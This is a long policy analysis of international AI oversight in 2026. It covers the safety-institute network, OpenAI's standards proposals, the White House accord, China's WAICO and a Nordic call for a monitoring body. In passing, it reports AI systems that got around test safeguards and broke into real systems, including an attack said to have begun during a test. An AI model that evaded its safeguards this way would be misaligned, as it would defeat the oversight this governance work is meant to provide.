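The UN panel can only review research that others have published. Testing an unreleased model takes specialists and the developer's cooperation, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes to do this testing. Since November 2024, an international network has linked the institutes of its ten members. The network exchanges methods and issues guidance but has no authority over companies. In 2026 OpenAI twice proposed building a larger, US-led body on institutes like these.

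### Ten members, without China

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the same members as at the founding. France belongs both in its own right and through the European Union. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no Latin American members.

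The British institute's account lists the network's members but does not explain how another state could join. A country with an institute is not automatically a member. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's list of countries with institutes, which includes Germany and India. Germany takes part in the network only through the European Union, and India does not take part.

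The account also gives no reason for China's absence. The most likely explanation is that the United States started the network and chose countries it already worked with. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) credits the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with creating the network. Guests from industry and civil society attended the network's meeting in July 2026, but the British account mentions none from China. The United States and China discuss AI incidents through a separate bilateral channel. Members can still test the models that Chinese companies release openly, but the network gives them no access to Chinese models before release.

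### From "safety" to "measurement"

The United States was the first to hold the network's chair, through Elizabeth Kelly, the director of its institute. She resigned after President Trump took office in January 2025, and the post stayed vacant for months. In July 2025 the members elected Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

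At the same meeting the members argued about the word "safety" in the network's name. The American and British governments had dropped the word from the names of their institutes. The United States wanted "standards" in the network's name and Britain wanted "security", while Japan, Singapore and South Korea preferred to keep "safety". The members postponed the decision to December 2025, when they met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name contains none of the three disputed words, which suggests that the members look for consensus instead of outvoting one another.

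Britain also took over as "Network Coordinator" in December, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which did not name a person for the role.

The network's stated aim is now to strengthen the science of evaluation, so that governments and businesses can adopt AI with more confidence. This is a narrower task than deciding which models are safe. Members can agree on how to measure a model's skill at hacking, for example, while disagreeing about how skilled a model must be before it is too dangerous to release. This narrower aim probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network after its change of government.

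### What the institutes do together

Two institutes can test the same model and get different results. One may allow the model more computing time, give it better tools or count a partly correct answer as a success. The network's first guidance document, which the members completed for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, aims to reduce such differences. It covers four parts of a test:

- Evaluators should define what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks.
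- They should make both the model's settings and the scoring comparable with those of other tests.
- They should work on "elicitation", which means adjusting the prompts and tools until the model performs as well as it can. A tester who gives up too early may miss a dangerous ability.
- They should keep adequate logs and look for technical faults that could distort the results.

The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who are testers independent of the developer. The network, abbreviated NAAIMES, considers them crucial to trusted adoption of AI (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance builds on an earlier document from NIST, the American standards agency. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on AI agents.

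The institutes also run tests together. In 2025 the South Korean institute was working with Britain and Singapore on defences against deepfakes, tests of language models in several languages and the security of groups of AI agents. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told THE AI that the multilingual tests examine how a model's answers vary with language and culture. Such tests suit a network because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language, and few institutes have staff who can judge replies in many languages. Kim described the aims of the tests but not their findings, so his account is weak evidence of how much the cooperation has achieved.

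Individual members have published their own advice. The French institute recommends that evaluators with little time or money first settle which decision a test will inform, and run simple tests before expensive ones. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold some details, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. That caution is reasonable, but it means the institutes that most need help may not get the most sensitive results.

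*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, suggested that members could jointly pay for a secretariat and help those with few resources take part in working groups. It also proposed that the network cooperate with the UN's scientific panel, contributing technical skill and speed while the UN provides the broad membership that the network lacks.

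### Access to unreleased models

Membership in the network does not give an institute the right to see a model before its release. The British institute gets early access through voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It is the best-funded government body of its kind, but Britain has no major AI developer of its own. The voluntary arrangement proved insecure in September 2026.

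Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the British institute access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the company had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given access to no organisation outside the United States. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

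Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* repeats an American official's explanation that the firms were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration also wanted time to protect American computer systems first. Because some of these models can break into other systems, this was a serious reason for a short delay, but it does not explain why a close ally could not test them at the same time.

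The administration then reversed its position. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, in The Business Times, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with the British institute. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

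The White House did not have to break any agreement with Britain, because it had only made a request to companies. Both countries belong to the network, but nothing in the network's stated aims obliges one member to let another test its companies' models. A member with no agreement of its own is in a weaker position than Britain, because it must either test a model after its public release or rely on what the American and British institutes choose to share. A test after release is too late to affect the developer's decision to release the model, and can only warn users or prompt a correction.

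### The companies' proposals of 2026

OpenAI made its first proposal in May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing for talks with President Xi Jinping. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that OpenAI would support an American-led body that included China. The body could resemble the IAEA, and governments could build it by linking CAISI with other countries' institutes, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*

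The comparison with the IAEA is a better argument for China's membership than for American leadership, because both countries sit on the agency's board but neither has a veto. Lehane's reported remarks do not make clear whether the new body would inspect companies.

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that, at a private lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition closed to China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and the dangers of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The article compares the proposed coalition to NATO.

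The three executives may have agreed less than this suggests. The account of Amodei's remarks comes from one anonymous source. Sam Altman, in remarks that OpenAI passed to reporters, called for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing", impartial analysis of risks and a place for governments to cooperate. He did not exclude anyone in the quoted passages, and only a month earlier his company had wanted China to take part.

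On 9 September 2026, OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, in which Lehane (2026) called for compatible international approaches to measuring AI and controlling its risks, including deciding when developers should slow down or stop. He thought the United States would first have to set credible standards at home.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September. In it the company asked the United States to lead work on technical standards for frontier AI. It was especially concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of developing their successors. As Constantin describes the plan, CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process, drawing on the other countries' institutes. The standards would cover three subjects:

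- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, and how much research inside a company AI does without people;
- which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that the incident rules would apply to both pre-release tests and real-world events. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also wanted secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another of weaknesses and threats.

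| Proposal | Leader | Who could join | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | United States, with CAISI linked to other institutes | Countries around the world, including China | None described |
| Company heads at the G7, June | United States | Partner countries, without China | None described |
| OpenAI, 21 September | United States, through CAISI and industry bodies | Countries around the world, with no entry test named | None; each government decides whether to adopt the standards |

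### Standards without votes

The reports of the three proposals do not mention a governing board, a voting rule or a budget. OpenAI's September text helps explain this omission. The company did not want the standards to serve as licences or to require a review before release, and national governments would decide whether to write them into law. Because states could ignore the standards, they would have less need for the power to veto them.

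OpenAI cited aviation as a field where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority. Aviation rules require a government to give notice when it departs from a standard, but the reported parts of OpenAI's plan include no such requirement. Adding one would place little burden on governments.

OpenAI has been willing to accept stricter rules at home. Its June 2026 policy blueprint called for mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block" a release, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger thezvi. The company has therefore supported compulsory testing at home and voluntary standards abroad, and neither proposal gives evaluators the power to stop a model. Lehane did want shared rules for slowing or stopping development, but the only related item among the three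 subjects Constantin lists from the later text is a trigger for human review.

Without votes, whoever writes the drafts would have much of the control. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so an agency of one member would manage the process. Other governments could refuse the finished standard, but they would have less chance to change it, like the states that joined the drafting of the IAEA's statute late. OpenAI said that the standards should not favour particular companies or countries and that the work should include open-model developers, independent experts and academics. The plan as reported gives these groups only a right to be consulted, which would help them less than a vote.

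### Should the United States lead?

The practical argument for American leadership is that most frontier developers are American. The US government can compel them to cooperate, and the events of September 2026 suggest that it can also stop them from cooperating with others. An international body that the United States opposed might never see the most important models before their release.

OpenAI adds that different national rules could make test results hard to compare and shared dangers hard to manage, and that the United States is influential in international finance, trade, defence and technology. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company as writing that the United States was "well positioned to lead". Anonymous sources said the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed at the G7 lunch that the United States could take a leading part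 in setting standards.

Testing capacity is a weaker argument for US leadership. Many testing experts work for American companies, but the best-funded public institute is British. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in October that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the country as an "honest broker". But a British-led body would still depend on the US government for access to most frontier models.

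This dependence is also the main objection to American leadership. A few days before the G7 lunch, the Trump administration made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its new Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds. European governments already feared that Washington had a "kill switch" for the AI they used. A US-led body could increase this dependence if members gave up their own testing or models in return for access that Washington could withdraw.

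American leadership has also been unreliable within the network. The position of chair was vacant after the change of US president in 2025, and Britain then took over. A permanent secretariat with its own budget would be less affected by an election in one country.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the outcome, since the standards would apply to its own and its competitors' models. That is a good reason to let others set the tests, though it does not make the proposal wrong. OpenAI also argued that leading would let the United States shape the worldwide framework and strengthen its own and its allies' networks. This argument may persuade American politicians, but it gives countries outside those networks little reason to trust the standards.

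An international body that tests American models will probably have to accept some American leadership. Other governments could still ask for conditions, such as Intelsat's rule that the United States needed partners' support for major decisions. An AI body could also give every member's institute a written right to test a model before release, and limit any delay on security grounds to a fixed number of days. None of the reported proposals contains such a guarantee.

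### Washington's answer: the accord of 29 September

The Trump administration did not take up the role the companies offered it. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 29 September he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his new term for AI). The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

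Under the accord, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company corrects any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
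4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives the reports and sees that the company deals with the problems.

Three of the four layers are inside the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Two auditors could therefore test similar models differently and get results that cannot be compared, which is the problem the network's guidance tries to solve. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had wanted CAISI to manage that task.

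The accord creates no legal duties, although it leaves open that lawmakers might eventually make its measures law. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as a call for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. OpenAI signed the accord twenty days after Lehane had asked for compulsory national rules. This was consistent with his position, because he had also supported voluntary standards as an immediate step.

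About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered voluntary commitments insufficient. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that their open letter of 13 October asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, with the register eventually made public. They wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Even if he is right, a shared register would help, because engineers in other industries learn from reports of one another's failures.

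The administration has since moved a little closer to compulsory reporting. In October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On 12 November the task force discussed its progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The statement about the meeting did not mention sharing the reports with other countries.

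### Beijing's answer

In its statements at the UN in September, China discussed international cooperation in general and did not name the companies' proposals. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation and the spread of open-source technology. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, he criticised an "us-versus-them clique" in technology and major powers that try to keep their lead through monopoly. The newsletter suggests that he may have meant the US government, or companies such as Anthropic, which wants any slowdown in AI development to preserve America's lead over China.

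His criticism fits the June proposal well, since it would have excluded China and given an American-led group control over access to models and chips. OpenAI's May plan would have let China join, but the body would have been led by China's main competitor, and China would not have known how many votes it would have or who could inspect its companies. China's complaint about "digital hegemony" suggests that an invitation alone would not have been enough.

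## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the American response

China announced its own international AI organisation ten months before OpenAI first proposed an American-led one. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has its headquarters in Shanghai and 38 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Its announced functions do not include inspecting companies or testing frontier models. It still affects the prospects for a monitoring body because it competes with American-led groups for members and influence over technical standards.

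### From Li Qiang's speech to 38 members

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He also presented a thirteen-point action plan for governing AI, whose principles include respect for sovereignty and a focus on development. In November President Xi Jinping told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that the organisation could work out international rules for AI, according to Ведомости's *Россия и Китай подписали соглашение о создании организации в области ИИ* (2026). By June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up preparations and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

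Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The signing came less than a year after Li's speech, while the IAEA's founders took almost three years to get from Eisenhower's speech to an approved statute. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not describe the negotiations, so it is hard to tell whether the other 28 founders shaped the text or signed what China gave them.

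More states signed within weeks. ChinaTechNews's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, counted 38 signatories by mid-August. The table covers 37 of them. Twenty-nine are named in РИА Новости's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). The other eight signed later and are listed in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They are Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

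| UN region | States in the region | Signed on 16 July | Signed by 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 10 | 13 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 12 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 5 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 29 | 37 |

Fewer than one in five UN members and about a quarter of African states have signed. Profit.kz's *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* names Qatar and Egypt among the first signatories, but neither is on the Russian agency's list.

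Kenya belongs both to WAICO and to the Western-led network of AI safety institutes, which has no Chinese member.

### An agreement with its main rules unclear

The standing committee of China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the founding agreement, according to 新华网's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026). Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November that Russia's prime minister had since signed a decree accepting the agreement.

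It is uncertain whether the agreement is in force. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the day it enters into force, but the Russian decree took effect the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia. It is also unclear how many of the 38 founders must ratify. On 9 November China's foreign ministry repeated the figure of 38 and said it was still working to get the organisation running, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

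The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. Клерк.ру adds that WAICO will help members coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine.

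The official summaries do not explain how WAICO will make decisions or choose its head, and they do not describe a governing board, voting rule, budget or role for companies. China has invited every country to join and has not announced a test of shared values, but the formal terms for later members are unclear. On safety, the summaries mention only the aim of promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. They do not mention any right for WAICO to access models, demand records or investigate incidents.

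The founders may have left some of these questions for later. Рамблер's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации по искусственному интеллекту* reports that the Russian foreign ministry said Russia would help improve the organisation's working mechanisms so that they reflect every member's interests, which suggests that the rules may be incomplete.

### Fifteen institutions on one scale

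A month before the signing, William Guey and four colleagues compared WAICO with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements in a draft study, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They coded how each one admits members, how complete its machinery is and which principles it emphasises. An emphasis scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and five of these scores make up an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

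The index runs from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scores −2.0, which requires full marks for both rights and safety and zero for the other three components. A separate breadth score runs from 0 for a closed group to 1 for a body open to every state. The machinery score is out of 5 and counts arrangements such as a charter and a defined membership.

| Institution or agreement | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery (0–5) |
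|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as China proposed it | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
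| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues found that WAICO is designed to admit any state, apply no test of values and focus on development. Among the fifteen cases in the study, only China's 2023 initiative has the same combination, and it is a declaration without an organisation. The study also gives some support to China's complaint that existing bodies neglect poorer countries. On a scale from 0 to 2 for emphasis on the global divide in AI, six of the eight Western-led cases scored 0 and none scored 2, while six of the other seven cases scored 2.

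The finding that WAICO stands almost alone is less solid than it looks. The index adds the scores for three principles and subtracts the scores for two, so a body that fully emphasised all five would score +1, on the same side as WAICO. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every state and also treats development as a central aim, has exactly that score. Raising one of its emphasis scores by half a point would bring it level with China's 2023 initiative and make WAICO's corner of the map noticeably less empty.

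The study also reports that bodies that select members by their values lean towards rights and safety. This is partly a result of the method, because a body that admits states based on their commitment to human rights is almost certain to score well on rights.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They selected fifteen prominent cases from more than a hundred and have not tested whether independent coders would give the same scores. They coded WAICO from China's statements about a proposed body, while several of the others have negotiated legal texts. The signed agreement has since given WAICO a charter and a list of members, so its score for machinery should rise. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Outside coders would therefore be especially useful, although the affiliation does not show bias and anyone can check the published data.

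The team also made three predictions for others to check. WAICO would mainly attract developing countries, impose no political condition on entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. The first has held. China's open invitations fit the second, though the formal terms of entry would settle it. The third also looks right, since most WAICO members had not joined the partnership, although Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had already done so. The predictions were fairly safe because reports on which regions China had invited were already circulating when the team wrote.

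### Admission by shared values

The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, works on the opposite principle to WAICO, since joining it means declaring that a state already shares the members' values. Its founding statement commits members to developing AI responsibly, in line with human rights and their shared democratic values.

Such a test gives members some reason to trust one another, for example with sensitive results about a model's dangerous abilities. It also makes Chinese membership very unlikely, so an inspectorate with the same test would have no access to Chinese developers. WAICO could in theory admit the United States, China and everyone else, but joining demands so little that membership reveals almost nothing about a government's intentions. This does no harm in a body that organises training courses and discusses standards. Such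 easy entry would be a poor basis for handling AI companies' secrets, and Koremenos and colleagues would expect states to want a harder test once they had something to lose.

### Pax Silica and the unsent letter

The main American counterpart to WAICO is Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the inputs for advanced AI, including critical minerals, energy, semiconductors and computing infrastructure. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories. Thirty-five countries signed a separate American text, the AI Opportunity Statement, in June 2026.

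Financial Express points out that WAICO deals with cooperation and governance while Pax Silica deals with supply chains, so the two groups are not direct equivalents. A government could reasonably want to join both, WAICO for a say in standards and Pax Silica for chips.

The US State Department wanted to discourage this. In August it had a draft letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Reuters reported on 14 August that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not take part in both Pax Silica and the Chinese framework.

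ChinaTechNews reports that the draft was undated, that the department had not sent it by mid-August, and that it named neither China nor WAICO. The draft is therefore stronger evidence of what American officials were considering than of a settled policy. Li Yong, a Chinese trade scholar, had already accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market.

No one has reported a comparable rule for WAICO. China has little reason to object to dual membership, because a country that joins both groups still adds to WAICO's membership. The United States has more to protect, because members of Pax Silica are meant to be trusted partners in making and using advanced chips. American officials may fear that chips or know-how will reach China through a state with close ties to both sides.

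### Kazakhstan joins both, India joins one

Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in July, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that the organisation could become a leading institution for AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Madiyev said that states now compete for talent, computing power, data and the chance to help write international rules. Kazakhstan's interest in helping to write the rules is understandable, since it spent three decades looking for a regional group at the IAEA.

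The Kazakh government also wants a lot of computing hardware. It has built what it calls the region's most powerful supercomputer and is planning a "Data Center Valley" of up to one gigawatt, Profit.kz reports. A site that size would need very large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. But Kazakhstan shares long borders with China and Russia, both founding members of WAICO, so leaving WAICO would offend its two largest neighbours.

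A strict American rule would thus put Kazakhstan in a difficult position. It would also be awkward for the United States, since Kazakhstan is a large mining country and Pax Silica is partly about minerals. If the United States made an exception for one useful member, other governments would ask for the same.

India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. It is not among the 37 known signatories of WAICO, although fellow BRICS members Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa all signed. The Indian government described Pax Silica as a strategic partnership on critical minerals, semiconductors, AI systems and the infrastructure to run them. This suits India's plans to make chips and expand computing capacity at home. The Indian Council of World Affairs, a think tank in New Delhi, said in August that membership could also bring investment and more diplomatic leverage.

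According to Financial Express, India still wants to influence global AI standards instead of simply adopting those of others, and it has interests in both Washington and Beijing. It can work with different countries on different technologies as long as the groups stay open. If they become exclusive, India will have no vote on any standards that WAICO writes, and Indian companies may still have to meet those standards to sell in WAICO countries.

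Southeast Asia has split in a similar way. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, while Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam have signed the WAICO agreement. In August, China and the United States were both seeking more support in the region.

### Wider access or Chinese influence

WAICO's supporters present it as a remedy for exclusion. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that governance lags behind AI's rapid advance and that developing countries are seriously under-represented. Guterres gave this view some support in Shanghai, saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

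The complaint is fair, because the UN counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven earlier AI initiatives. WAICO could only partly address it. Even if all 38 founders had been among those 118 countries, 80 would still be left out, and several founders, including China, already belonged to at least one of the initiatives.

A seat would also be worth more if it came with resources. China has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, but only Chinese state media have reported the figure. Chinese companies already release models that anyone can download, so countries don't have to join WAICO to use them. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. Downloads are an imprecise measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times.

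On a less favourable reading, China wants to influence the rules through a body it dominates. It proposed the organisation, hosts it, keeps the official copy of the agreement and receives other governments' acceptances. Xi mentioned international rules in his November 2025 speech, and technical standards are among WAICO's main functions. Standards that suit Chinese models would help Chinese companies sell abroad, much as American companies would gain from standards drafted under CAISI. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, also expected membership to help promote Russian AI in foreign markets, according to Интерфакс's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

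China's doctrine is another reason to expect such influence. In a position paper of 23 July 2026, presented at the UN a week after the signing, the government argued that every country has the right to choose its own path of technical development and should respect the "digital sovereignty" of others. Many governments will like this principle because it discourages foreign interference in how they use AI, but it is harder to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into a data centre.

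Guey and colleagues consider three roles for WAICO: a competitor to Western clubs, a complement to the UN, and a place where developing countries agree on positions to take into larger forums. They think the third role fits its design best and call it "a caucus with an address". That is plausible, though a caucus will often adopt the positions of a member that has far more money and expertise than the rest.

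WAICO may give poor countries training and usable standards while also extending Chinese influence. So far, China has gained more than the other members, because it already has the headquarters and the credit for founding the organization, while their benefits are mostly promises. The voting rule and the budget would be better evidence of the other members' influence than speeches. If China pays most of the costs and chooses the head, they will find it hard to change a draft standard. They would have a real chance if contributions followed a scale like the UN's and each state had a vote.

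### One monitor between two blocs

Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica could become a shared monitor by adding members one at a time. China founded WAICO and the United States founded Pax Silica, and each of these two leading AI powers would see joining the other's organization as accepting its competitor's leadership. The Russian foreign ministry wants WAICO to treat the UN as the main forum for discussing AI. The UN would be the obvious neutral place for a monitor, but the United States voted against even its advisory panel.

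Competition between the two groups also weakens one of the best incentives for accepting inspection, which is access to technology. The nuclear treaty trades technology for safeguards, but such a trade works best when the main suppliers insist on the same condition. If the United States and China each offer chips, models or training to win members, a government that dislikes inspection can choose an offer that doesn't require it. This competition may well benefit smaller countries by giving them more access to AI, but neither supplier would get much safety in return.

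Separate technical standards would create another problem, because each bloc would tend to trust its own tests. An inspector might then have to settle which method to use before examining the model. Governments could avoid some of this by adopting a few common standards early, such as how to classify an incident, and leaving the rest to each bloc.

There are reasons to be less pessimistic. A 2020 article by Cihon, Maas and Kemp, which Guey and colleagues cite, found that fragmented governance has benefits as well as costs, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. A stronger reason is that the United States and the Soviet Union founded the IAEA as a joint inspectorate while leading opposing military alliances, and a monitor for frontier AI needs the consent of very few governments. But it helped that neither superpower had to open its own weapons programme to the IAEA, whereas an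 AI monitor would have to examine American and Chinese companies from the start.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates is among those who want the United States and China in one body. He told Reuters that he was seeking a meeting with Xi later in 2026 to discuss rules for dangerous models, and proposed an institution that would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation safety and environmental agreements. Countries with ties to both sides, such as Kazakhstan and Kenya, could help, for instance by hosting the staff or supplying inspectors both powers would accept. A rule that forced every government to choose a side would leave few such countries, so Washington would at least have to exempt a safety body from it.

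## The Finland–Norway declaration and the Paris Call

In the autumn of 2026 a group of governments that lead neither WAICO nor Pax Silica took the first steps towards a monitoring body of their own. On 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a declaration that asks UN members to explore creating such a body. On 9 November France followed with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed. Both texts are non-binding, and neither the United States nor China signed either one.

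Most of the sponsors are middle powers, a loose term for states other than the United States and China that have diplomatic or technical influence.

### What the declaration asks for

The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around test safeguards and broke into real systems. It makes three requests, each to a different audience:

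- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also see that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
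- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The declaration's wording is cautious. It asks companies to test their models, but testing is mandatory only if a government requires it. An institution that enables verification might leave the actual checking to others, and one that convenes states can hold meetings without having the power to stop a model. The declaration does not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. Støre went slightly further in a press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), saying that frontier development must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it.

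A duty to test before release would not by itself have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began during a test.

Counts of the signatory countries range from 20 to more than 30. On 21 September the declaration listed 22 leaders from 20 countries, since two were Finnish and one was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Reports of 22 countries, such as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, probably come from counting each leader as a country. Global Dispatches, a newsletter about the UN, reported about 26 on 22 September, and another newsletter, Regroup Playbook, reported more than 30 later in the autumn. These later figures may well be right, because the declaration remained open for signature, but neither newsletter lists the names.

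The first 20 countries included some from each of the two groups competing for members. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO, while Australia and Singapore helped found Pax Silica. Eleven of the 20 are European, and none is in Latin America. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that Britain and France were missing from the first list. Italy and Poland were also missing.

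### Seats, votes, money and the UN

The declaration does not mention a governing board, a voting rule or a budget. As Hindustan Times points out, it also does not create an agency or set thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate all of these.

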